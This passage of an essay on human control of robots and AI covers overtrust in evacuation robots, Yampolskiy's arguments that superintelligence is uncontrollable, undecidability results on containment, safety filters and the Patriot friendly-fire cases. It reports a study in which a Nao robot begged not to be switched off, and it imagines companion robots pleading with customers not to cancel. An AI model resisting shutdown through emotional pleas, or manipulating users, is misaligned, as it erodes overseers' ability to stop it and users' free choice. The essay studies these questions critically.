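If a woman tries to move a mug of hot tea away from her grandson and the decoder mistakes left for right, the arm could pour the tea over him. If she moves the robot hand towards the mug while still deciding whether to drink, the assisting software might grab it. The second case is close to how the UCLA arm was designed to work. It had no separate command for grasping, so the software treated moving near a block as a decision to take it. In one early trial, the software picked up the wrong block because it used a rule that took account of the direction in which the man was steering.

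Those who hold the woman responsible can point out that she chose to use the arm near a child, knowing that it sometimes errs. Drivers are responsible for their cars even if they don't understand the engine. She could also see the arm move and try to correct it. And it seems inconsistent to credit a user for a successful drink but blame the machine for a spill. Hochberg and colleagues write that their participant drank her coffee "solely of her own volition", although prepared actions closed the hand and tilted the bottle.

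Someone who imagines closing her hand in order to close a robot's hand acts as deliberately as someone who presses a button. Criminal law traditionally looks for a willed movement of the body, but the fact that her body does not move is weak evidence that she did nothing.

Comparing the user of a brain-controlled robot arm to a driver is misleading because she may never have given the command that the arm carried out. A driver knows which way she turned the wheel, but a woman who imagines reaching for a mug learns how the decoder interpreted her brain signals only when the arm moves, perhaps too late to stop it. An able-bodied person can also think about reaching for a mug without doing so, whereas a decoder may not distinguish considering a movement from attempting it. The comparison is also unfair to someone who cannot move, because a driver can take the bus instead, while she may have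 to wait for someone else to lift the mug for her.

A veto would weaken this objection. *Help, hope, and hype* (2017), by Jens Clausen and colleagues, including John Donoghue, one of the leaders of the 2012 trial, recommended that every semi-autonomous device of this kind let the user veto an action the machine has begun. The veto needs its own channel, such as an eye movement or a blink, because a stop command that passes through the same decoder can fail for the same reason as the command it is meant to cancel. Someone who cannot move at all may have no second channel. Even a good veto takes time to use, so a slow arm that pauses before it grasps protects the user better than a fast one.

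On balance, the user should be responsible for what she tried to do and where she chose to use the arm, provided she knew roughly how often it fails. The manufacturer should be responsible for movements that the assistant completes without a clear decision from her, since the manufacturer could have built in a pause or a separate grasp command. A record of the decoded commands and of α would help distinguish these cases, although α measures only how much the user and the assistant each contributed to the velocity. The assistant may contribute 70% of the velocity and still be carrying out her plan.

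Blame for ordinary decoding errors is harder to assign. Collinger's participant failed in about one trial in twelve after months of practice with some of the best equipment of its day, and nobody had been careless. If such a failure scalds a child, there may be a real responsibility gap, unlike in Tempe, where both the driver and Uber had neglected clear duties. The child's family can still receive compensation, because a manufacturer or an insurer can pay for an injury that was nobody's fault.

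## Robots that people follow, or hesitate to switch off

People do not always use the control they have, even when a robot does not touch them or block their way. In one well-known experiment, most participants in a smoke-filled building followed a robot instead of leaving through a marked exit in another direction. In another, some participants left a small humanoid robot on after it pleaded with them, although they could have switched it off with a button.

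### A guide robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the real purpose of the study.

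1. The participant followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and sometimes led the participant into the wrong room first and drove in circles.
2. Behind a closed door, the participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.
3. The experimenters filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.
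4. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs through which the participant had come in.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller studies of different failures. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, during the emergency the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. The institute's statement that every volunteer followed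 the robot is therefore true only of the main experiment.

The team suggests that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological analysis, proposes that danger explains this difference, because people in danger depend more on the robot and may shift responsibility onto it.

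Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The smoke was in the hallway the participants had come through, so it made sense to go the other way whatever they thought of the robot. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room might also still have information from the fire alarm about where the fire is. Neither point explains why anyone would follow it towards a dark room, but only a few people faced that choice. The main result is also uncertain because the sample was small. All 13 people who had seen the robot fail still followed it, but this could easily happen by chance if only 85 per cent of people would do so.

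### When there is a crowd to follow

Alan Wagner, one of the 2016 experimenters, later helped run a virtual version with remote participants. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports how many of them followed the robots. In some trials one robot led the participant all the way to the exit, and in others a series of robots pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

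| Situation | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

With one robot leading and no crowd, a mistake by the robot reduced the share of people who followed it by only 15 percentage points, so most still followed a robot they had seen fail. The crowd reduced the share by twice as much. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also found that most people in a simulated emergency followed the crowd rather than the robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that participants were more likely to follow a robot that gave reasons for its directions.

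These experiments took place on a screen, and Wagner says that attempts to confirm such simulations with physical robots have had "mixed results". The only other team he knew of that had tested a physical evacuation robot with people reported that about 12 per cent of evacuees followed it. The 2016 result is therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow a robot out of a busy office building, though it shows how strongly a robot can influence someone who has little other information.

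Robinette's team concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). The second option is the realistic one, but their experiment casts some doubt on it, because participants followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. According to the institute, participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. A warning would therefore probably have to appear then, and the robot would have to stop pointing the way.

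### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) studied 85 people. Their average age was 23, and nearly all were students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They believed they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

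Nao followed a social script with about half the participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and saying it was looking forward to its birthday. With the others it followed a purely functional script, recording each answer and moving on. Afterwards a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao then cried out to 43 of them, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of the dark. It stayed silent with the other 42.

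Thirteen of the 43 who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Whether the earlier conversation had been social or functional made no significant difference to this choice. It did affect how long people hesitated before they first tried to switch the robot off:

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
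| Functional | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest after the social conversation. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a robot that had so far behaved like a machine confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. The standard deviation in the group that saw this outburst was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, so a few very slow participants probably account for much of the difference. The averages also leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off.

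Eight of the 14 people who left the Nao robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Participants with very negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whether or not it objected.

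This experiment supports only limited conclusions. Nobody told the participants to switch the robot off, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. Most were taking technical degrees and probably suspected that someone was observing them. The experiment also compared the robot's objection only with silence, so it doesn't show whether the plea itself delayed people or whether any surprising remark would have done so.

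Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments that show how much the instructions matter. In a 2007 study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people told to switch off a robot hesitated three times as long if it had been agreeable and intelligent in a game beforehand. But when Bartneck's team repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim, every participant gave the maximum electric shock, although many showed compassion for the robot. In the corresponding experiment with a human victim, who only pretended to receive shocks, 40 per cent gave the maximum. In another study, everyone told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so. A robot's distress seems to influence people most when no human authority is pressing them to ignore it.

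A more recent and larger study, *When a feature becomes a bug*, surveyed 519 people about how willing they would be to deactivate a robot and how uncomfortable they expected to feel. Those who were more willing tended to expect less discomfort, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.455), so some people would presumably switch the robot off and feel bad about it. People can also act differently from how they say they would. In the virtual evacuations, Wagner found that participants' recorded movements often conflicted with their own accounts.

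Horstmann's Nao could speak only prewritten lines. A robot with a modern language model can compose a plea to suit the situation and mention things its owner told it last week. Horstmann's experiment, from 2018, cannot show whether this would make the plea more persuasive or whether people who use chatbots every day have learned to discount such talk.

### How Kismet made people step back

A robot can influence people without words. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had large eyes, movable ears and lips, and a neck, but no wheels or legs. Its cameras worked best when a person's face was at a certain distance. If someone came too close, its software made the head draw back, and people usually stepped back in response.

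This was a feedback loop like those that engineers build into machines, except that it depended on a person to move. Kismet could not drive away from the visitor, so it made a movement that prompted the visitor to back away. People read the movement as a sign of discomfort and gave Kismet more room, as they would an uncomfortable person, and they did not need to believe that it felt anything to respond this way.

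Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass called this general tendency the media equation. In their view, people automatically apply social rules to machines that show a few social cues, such as using language or taking a role a person would normally fill. For most of human history only other humans did these things, so people had no need to tell real social cues from artificial ones. People even see simple shapes on a screen as alive if they appear to move with a purpose.

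The way a robot moves also affects how well people can predict it. Lorenz cites evidence that people react faster and more smoothly when a robot's heading, head position and gaze all point to the same goal. A delivery robot that looks left before it turns left therefore helps people nearby anticipate the turn. But the same cues can mislead people, and Lorenz warns that a robot may look more capable than it is, which frustrates them when it fails to respond sensibly.

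Robots can also influence people when there is no danger or pleading. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which participants picked bricks of different values. At the start they could see a brick of the highest possible value, so they had no reason to look further. When the robot indicated a brick hidden from their view, they took that one instead about 30 per cent of the time. They may have trusted the robot too much or wanted to be nice to it.

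### Who gains control when a company designs the expressions

The participants in Horstmann's experiment met most of the conditions of control. The button worked, they knew what it did, they had plenty of time, and the robot could not overrule them. But the robot's objection changed whether they wanted to press the button. People who use a checklist that takes a person's wishes as given will miss this kind of influence.

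The control that the person loses passes to whoever decides what the robot says, not to the robot. Nao had no wish to stay on, and the experimenters chose its words. With a commercial robot, the manufacturer would choose them. Suppose a company rents out companion robots by the month, and its software makes the robot lower its head and say it will miss the customer whenever she tries to cancel. She can still cancel, but a lonely customer may well pay for another month. The company may end up with such a message without intending to, because the saddest farewell may be the one it keeps if it tests several on thousands of robots and picks whichever loses the fewest customers.

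The same techniques can benefit the people they influence. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots "be authoritative", with flashing lights like those of emergency vehicles and forceful gestures, because many people ignore fire alarms. He considers it acceptable for a robot to demand that people leave, since the purpose is to save their lives, but probably unethical for it to threaten those who refuse. He also wants developers to show that such a robot will do no harm before anyone deploys it. This condition matters because an authoritative manner makes people follow wrong directions as well as right ones.

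A useful test of a robot's influence is whether the person would still accept it if she knew how it worked and whom it served. Most people would accept Kismet's withdrawal, which helped the robot see them, and a guide robot's flashing lights. Few would accept the farewell used to sell another month's rent. The test also separates a plea from a warning. A robot that is lifting a patient should say so when a nurse reaches for the off switch, because she needs to know, while a claim to be afraid of the dark would tell her only what the robot was scripted to say.

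### Is complete control over a humanlike robot desirable?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks whether complete control is always good. By complete control he means that one person understands a machine, can monitor, steer and stop it, and has it follow their wishes, all in a wide range of circumstances.

Nyholm's argument starts from how people judge control elsewhere in life. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, as part of virtue or dignity. Controlling another adult is bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. He then applies both judgements to machines:

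- Some AI systems pursue their users' goals and can count as extensions of the users' own agency. Controlling them is then a form of self-control. The brain-controlled arm, which Nyholm does not discuss, would be a natural example.
- A robot that looks and behaves like a human represents a person. Wanting complete control over it therefore represents something wrong, even if the robot feels nothing.

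Nyholm's second claim is about what the owner's behaviour symbolises. It does not depend on any harm to the robot, because he is sceptical that robots will ever have humanlike minds. In his example, someone makes a robotic copy of you and sells it to a buyer who wants to control it completely. Many people would find this disturbing, although the copy is only a machine. He thinks it would be less troubling for the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro to control the robot he built in his own image than to control Erica, his robot in the form of a young woman.

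Nyholm's argument is weakest in moving from what a thing represents to how one may treat it. A puppet represents a person, and a puppeteer controls it completely, but nobody objects. Nyholm could reply that a puppeteer's audience knows it is watching a performance, whereas the owner of a household robot gives it orders all day and may get used to ordering about something that looks like a woman. But that is a claim about habits rather than symbols, and it would need evidence. The example of the copy is more convincing, though perhaps mainly because the buyer seems to want power over a real person.

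A more practical objection is that a robot is a product that can break someone's arm, so its makers owe its users a working off switch whatever it looks like. The EU's emergency-stop requirement makes no exception for robots that look friendly. Nyholm largely agrees, saying that lacking control over humanoid robots might be unsafe. He calls this a dilemma, and his main answer is to avoid building humanoids without a strong reason. He accepts that there may be one for Kaspar, a robot used in experimental treatment of autistic children, but not for Tesla's humanoid.

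The objection therefore works only against the claim that respect for the robot would justify leaving out the switch, which Nyholm does not make. The objection also suggests a compromise, which is to leave out human features the robot does not need. A warehouse robot may need legs to climb stairs and hands to use tools made for people, but not a human face or a frightened voice. Omitting these would reduce both the symbolic problem and the user's reluctance to switch the robot off.

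### Care robots and the value of the uncontrollable

People want more than safety from a robot that looks after them. In "Out of control: Flourishing with carebots through embodied design" (2024), the philosopher Anco Peeters argues that care robots should be designed to help people flourish. This aim can conflict with obedience. A woman recovering from a hip operation might tell her robot to bring her tea, and a perfectly obedient robot would do so every time, while her muscles wasted away. If she had agreed to it beforehand, the robot could refuse for reasons she herself holds, and offer her its arm and walk with her to the kitchen instead.

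The duty to provide an off switch limits how far such a robot may push her, since her agreement to be encouraged means little if she cannot withdraw it. The robot may decline to fetch the tea, but it may not keep walking when she wants to stop. The switch must also keep the arm steady while she is leaning on it, as a category 2 stop would. Designers would have to decide whether a relative or nurse may restart the robot after she has stopped it.

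The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa makes a much broader case against control. *Humanity and Uncontrollability* (Susen, 2024) explains Rosa's key term, *Unverfügbarkeit*, for things that people cannot obtain, predict or produce at will, such as snowfall. Rosa argues that a completely planned and mastered world "would be a dead world", and that modern societies, by trying to make everything available and controllable, destroy what he calls resonance, the experience of a living relationship with someone or something.

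For robots, this suggests that owners will soon tire of a companion that always agrees with them. A manufacturer might respond by programming it to disagree now and then, or to have bad moods. But *Unverfügbarkeit* by definition cannot be engineered, so programmed surprises would hardly satisfy Rosa. His argument gives designers little guidance on how to build a better companion, and may be a reason to doubt that one can be manufactured.

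Susen replies that people also need control. He says a world in which nothing was known or planned would be lively but unliveable. His point seems clearly right for a machine that can injure someone, and an off switch removes less uncontrollability than Rosa's argument might suggest. Susen explains that uncontrollability can concern whether something happens, what happens, and how long it lasts. The switch lets the user control whether the robot runs and for how long, but not everything it does while running.

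## The order to stop the car: an argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

A passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this order to distinguish four kinds of control:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
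- Aligned control: the car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because its software has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

A car that obeys orders literally leaves the passenger in control, but she may get herself killed. The more the car interprets her orders, the better it can protect her from her own mistakes, but the less control she has. Yampolskiy concludes that people can be "either protected or respected, but not both", and that every design gives up some safety or some control.

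How much a passenger loses depends on the case. If she smells smoke, she loses very little when the car takes five seconds to reach the shoulder, but a car that drives on to a rest stop 10 kilometres away has badly misinterpreted her order. The EU's rule that a machine must stop as fast as possible without creating additional risks amounts to implicit control, and few people would feel disrespected by it. Yampolskiy's formal claim is only that no design offers both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, which is true but also applies to a taxi with a human driver.

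His objection to delegated control is stronger. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would no longer be us, so the AI would be serving somebody else. The car at the gym, for example, serves a fitter passenger who does not exist yet. Peeters's care robot, which declines to fetch the tea, is importantly different because the patient agreed to its encouragement beforehand.

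Yampolskiy focuses less on cars than on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person) that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and that systems built for one narrow task can in theory be safe because they have a finite number of choices. However, several of his arguments would apply to any robot with sufficiently capable software.

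### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining that someone orders a machine, "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

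The argument assumes that controlling a machine means making it follow every order that can be put into words. No one can give the order "Disobey!" with a joystick or a stop button, so the problem never comes up for many robots. A robot that takes spoken orders could reply that it cannot carry out that order, and its owner would be no worse off. The owner would not have lost control under Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires goals to be plausibly attainable.

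A related order could do real damage. Suppose a visitor tells a robot to ignore the next thing it hears, and the next thing is "Stop!" The designer has to decide in advance which order takes priority, and the sensible choice is to let no spoken order disable the stop command. The paradox is a good reason to rank orders, but it does not show that people cannot stop a robot.

### Why no program can check every other program

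The next argument rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea behind the proof with a program that defeats its own checker. For a robot arm, suppose a checker can examine any control program and determine whether it will ever make the arm hit someone. An engineer writes a program that runs the checker on a copy of itself, then swings the arm at the nearest person if the result is "safe" and keeps the arm still if the result is "dangerous". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

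Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) derive the same result directly from the halting problem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They imagine a program that runs a second program in isolation, then harms people if the second program finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether the combined program was harmful could also always tell whether the inner one halts, which Turing proved impossible. For example, the inner program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and a robot might swing its arm only if the search succeeds. Determining whether this robot is dangerous would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

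Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from harm to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which a checker can easily count.

For a robot maker, this means that no tool will correctly sort all possible control programs into safe and unsafe ones. But the maker can install only programs that she has proved safe and reject the rest, including some that would have been harmless. She can reject a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture without settling the conjecture. Melo and colleagues make the same point about AI in general, arguing that engineers can start from a few components and operations that are proven safe and build an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction.

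Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. He estimates that about 1 per cent of AI researchers work on safety. His basis is that a large conference may have 10,000 participants and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he calculates only about a 9 per cent chance that the first AI with general, human-level abilities will come from people who designed it for safety. In the other 91 per cent of cases, people would still have to deal with an arbitrary program.

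Workshop attendance is a poor basis for this estimate because it does not show who will build the system or what the law will require of them. An engineer who never attends a safety workshop may still have to prove that a robot's brakes work. Yampolskiy's reply is stronger for learned controllers, whose rules were not written by anyone and are hard to read. These controllers are the closest thing in robotics to the arbitrary program in Rice's theorem.

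Melo and colleagues point out, however, that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, because it has a fixed number of layers. In principle, one could test it on every possible input, although a robot with a camera would require far more tests than the humanoid's 30 joints. The guarantee covers only a single calculation. A robot runs its network repeatedly, each time in a situation that its earlier actions helped to create, so checking single outputs may miss a harmful sequence. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that must reach a final state after a limited number of steps. For a lawnmower, that could mean returning to its charging station after an hour.

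Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this does not go far enough. He accepts that an exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long, but he proves that no method can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate.

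This conclusion goes further than his theorem. The proof assumes that the system's way of modifying itself would turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. That assumption does not hold for a walking robot that can retrain its gait but cannot change the part that limits its speed, if safety means staying under that limit. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that such a robot is no longer fully general, which may be true, but few people need a warehouse robot that can change its own speed limit.

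Alfonseca and colleagues reply similarly to engineers who prove programs correct, arguing that these methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people want to build, since a machine can mop floors under restrictions that would perhaps prevent it from ending epidemics.

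### A machine that nobody can predict

Yampolskiy's third argument is also a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict every decision a superintelligence would make. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions. He adds that people might still predict its decisions better than chance, and that they may know its goals without knowing how it will pursue them.

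The proof is reasonable if "predict" means foreseeing every move, but control often requires much less foresight. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the next move, but she knows that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Someone standing 3 metres from a robot arm bolted to the floor with a reach of 1 metre knows that it will not touch her, however clever its software.

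Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control to include both full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. By this definition, a robot that chooses an unexpected route around a chair is not under complete control, even if every available route is safe.

A robot's body limits the physical effects of its decisions. A robot vacuum cleaner that weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 30 centimetres per second has about as much kinetic energy as a small apple dropped from 20 centimetres. No software can make it hit harder than its motors and battery allow. It could still trip someone at the top of the stairs, though, and these limits are less reassuring for a car, which can kill at ordinary driving speeds.

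The chess example also partly supports Yampolskiy. The beginner knows how the bishop moves but still loses. Rules that restrict each move may not prevent a bad outcome if the stronger player has enough legal moves. A robot that can talk or use the internet can act in many more ways than its arms and wheels allow. Horstmann's Nao could not physically stop anyone from pressing the button, yet its plea persuaded some people to leave it on.

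### The machine or its owners

A different objection is that Yampolskiy is worried about the wrong thing. In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) argue that AI remains controllable and that its apparent lack of control comes from social and cultural relations of power. They accept that AI may pose existential dangers, but think the danger comes from those who control AI, whose motives may conflict with the public interest. They also argue that talk of machines out of control distracts from how to govern them.

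San Francisco's trouble with Waymo fits their view. The city could not order the stalled cars to move, but Waymo could suspend its whole service. A machine that someone else controls may seem to have a will of its own, whether to the city or to a customer whose rented companion robot says it will miss her.

But some failures serve nobody's interests. Waymo did not want its cars to drive into closed construction zones, and it lost its freeway business in California because they did. Knowing who owned the cars would not have explained why the software mistook a closed lane for an open one. Hipólito and Podosky's argument also does not affect Yampolskiy's proofs, because it concerns who holds power over existing systems, while he asks whether anyone could control a system smarter than all of us. A regulator has to deal with both problems, because taking a robot away from a greedy owner does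 not repair its software, and a greedy owner can still misuse a robot that works.

### Limiting a robot without predicting it

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty of prediction by limiting what a machine can do, whatever its controller chooses. Melo and colleagues describe a simple version for AI systems in general, in which a second program checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. For a robot, engineers can base this check on the laws of motion.

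The reachable set contains every state that a machine could reach within a given time using any permitted input. Suppose a robot is moving along a corridor at 1 metre per second and can speed up or slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. After half a second it will be between 25 and 75 centimetres further on, whether it is controlled by a neural network, a person or a random-number generator. A person nearby who can walk at up to 1.6 metres per second can cover at most 80 centimetres in that half-second. If she starts more than 1.55 metres in front of the robot, the two cannot collide in that time.

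A reachable set shows what could happen, but the robot also needs a rule for which commands to allow. A control barrier function supplies one. It is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. In every safe state, at least one permitted input must satisfy

h' ≥ −γh

where h' is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A filter between the controller and the motors allows only inputs that meet this condition. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

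Consider a robot driving straight towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function. At 10 centimetres from the wall and 2 metres per second, d is still positive, but no braking can prevent the collision. The robot needs v²/(2a) to stop, so a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

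h = d − v²/(2a)

If the robot accelerates towards the wall at a rate u, which is negative when it brakes, then

h' = −v(1 + u/a)

Under full braking, u equals −a and h' is zero. The robot then uses up distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks. A permitted input therefore always exists, and while the robot is moving towards the wall the filter's rule becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With brakes that can slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and γ set at 2 per second, the filter allows the following at a speed of 2 metres per second:

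| Distance from wall | Distance left after an emergency stop (h) | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1 m/s² (brake at half force) |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (brake at full force) |

When the robot is 3 metres from the wall and the controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the filter passes the command on unchanged. At 2 metres, it replaces the command with zero. The robot can still drive up to the wall, but its speed is limited to 1 metre per second at 25 centimetres and 40 centimetres per second at 4 centimetres.

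The proof covers the formula and the brakes, not the controller, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. Neither is the halting problem, because the filter applies the brakes if the controller gets stuck in a calculation and sends no command in time. The controller can also keep learning, provided it cannot alter the filter. A real filter needs a somewhat larger margin because it measures and reacts with a delay. At 2 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second adds at least 20 centimetres.

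Yampolskiy argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart as it is, and would then need a controller of its own. The filter is a counterexample within its narrow task, since it uses one line of arithmetic to keep the robot from hitting the wall. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that filters are software too, so someone has to validate them, and that every extra component adds another possible failure. The objection is fair, but engineers can check a short formula much more thoroughly than a neural network. He also quotes a concession that a module restricting a system's actions is "marginally more feasible" to verify than the system itself.

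### When the model of the surroundings is wrong

The guarantee can fail even when the filter works exactly as designed, if the numbers in the formula are wrong. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes can slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second, half the assumed rate. When the robot is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the filter applies full braking, which would be just enough at the assumed rate. On the wet floor, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second.

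Measurement errors have a similar effect. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres, the robot can hit the wall at almost 0.9 metres per second while braking as hard as it can. If its laser scanner does not detect a glass door, the filter will not slow the robot for it.

Designers can allow for such errors by making cautious assumptions. If they assume the weaker brakes, the robot can travel no faster than 1.4 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the wall, even on a dry floor. They can also subtract the largest likely sensor error from every measured distance. Each precaution makes the robot slower, and it will still fail if conditions are worse than the designers assumed.

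People are harder to allow for than walls, because they move. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. A filter that relied on the same prediction would have let the car drive on. A filter based on reachable sets would only have needed to assume that whatever it had detected might move into the road, without classifying it as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. But the car needed about 2.2 seconds to stop from 72 km/h, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.3 metres. To rule out a collision, the car would have had to slow down for everyone within about 3 metres of its lane, so on a busy street it would have been driving slowly nearly all the time.

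A filter also prevents only the harm that somebody has described in terms the robot can measure, such as distance from a wall. A robot can hand a child a bottle of bleach without breaking any rule about speed or distance. Melo and colleagues consider writing the judging function the main practical difficulty of their own filter. Stopping can also cause harm. A humanoid that brakes too sharply may fall over, so its barrier function would have to include its balance.

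A filter also doesn't give the passenger any say over where the car goes. If the car ignored her order to stop, it could keep driving all night without breaking the braking rule, as long as it always had enough room to stop.

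## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

A person who can stop a machine, and knows how, can still let it do the wrong thing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the air and classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the battery fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Sharma and Pursiainen consider this difference between approval and override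 crucial. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

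The inquiry found many contributing factors, including these:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
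- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew therefore had a suitable option, the authority to choose it, and at least some time, but they lacked the knowledge that would have given them a reason to wait. They believed the symbol on the screen, so every second of delay seemed to put their own lives at risk.

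### The F/A-18

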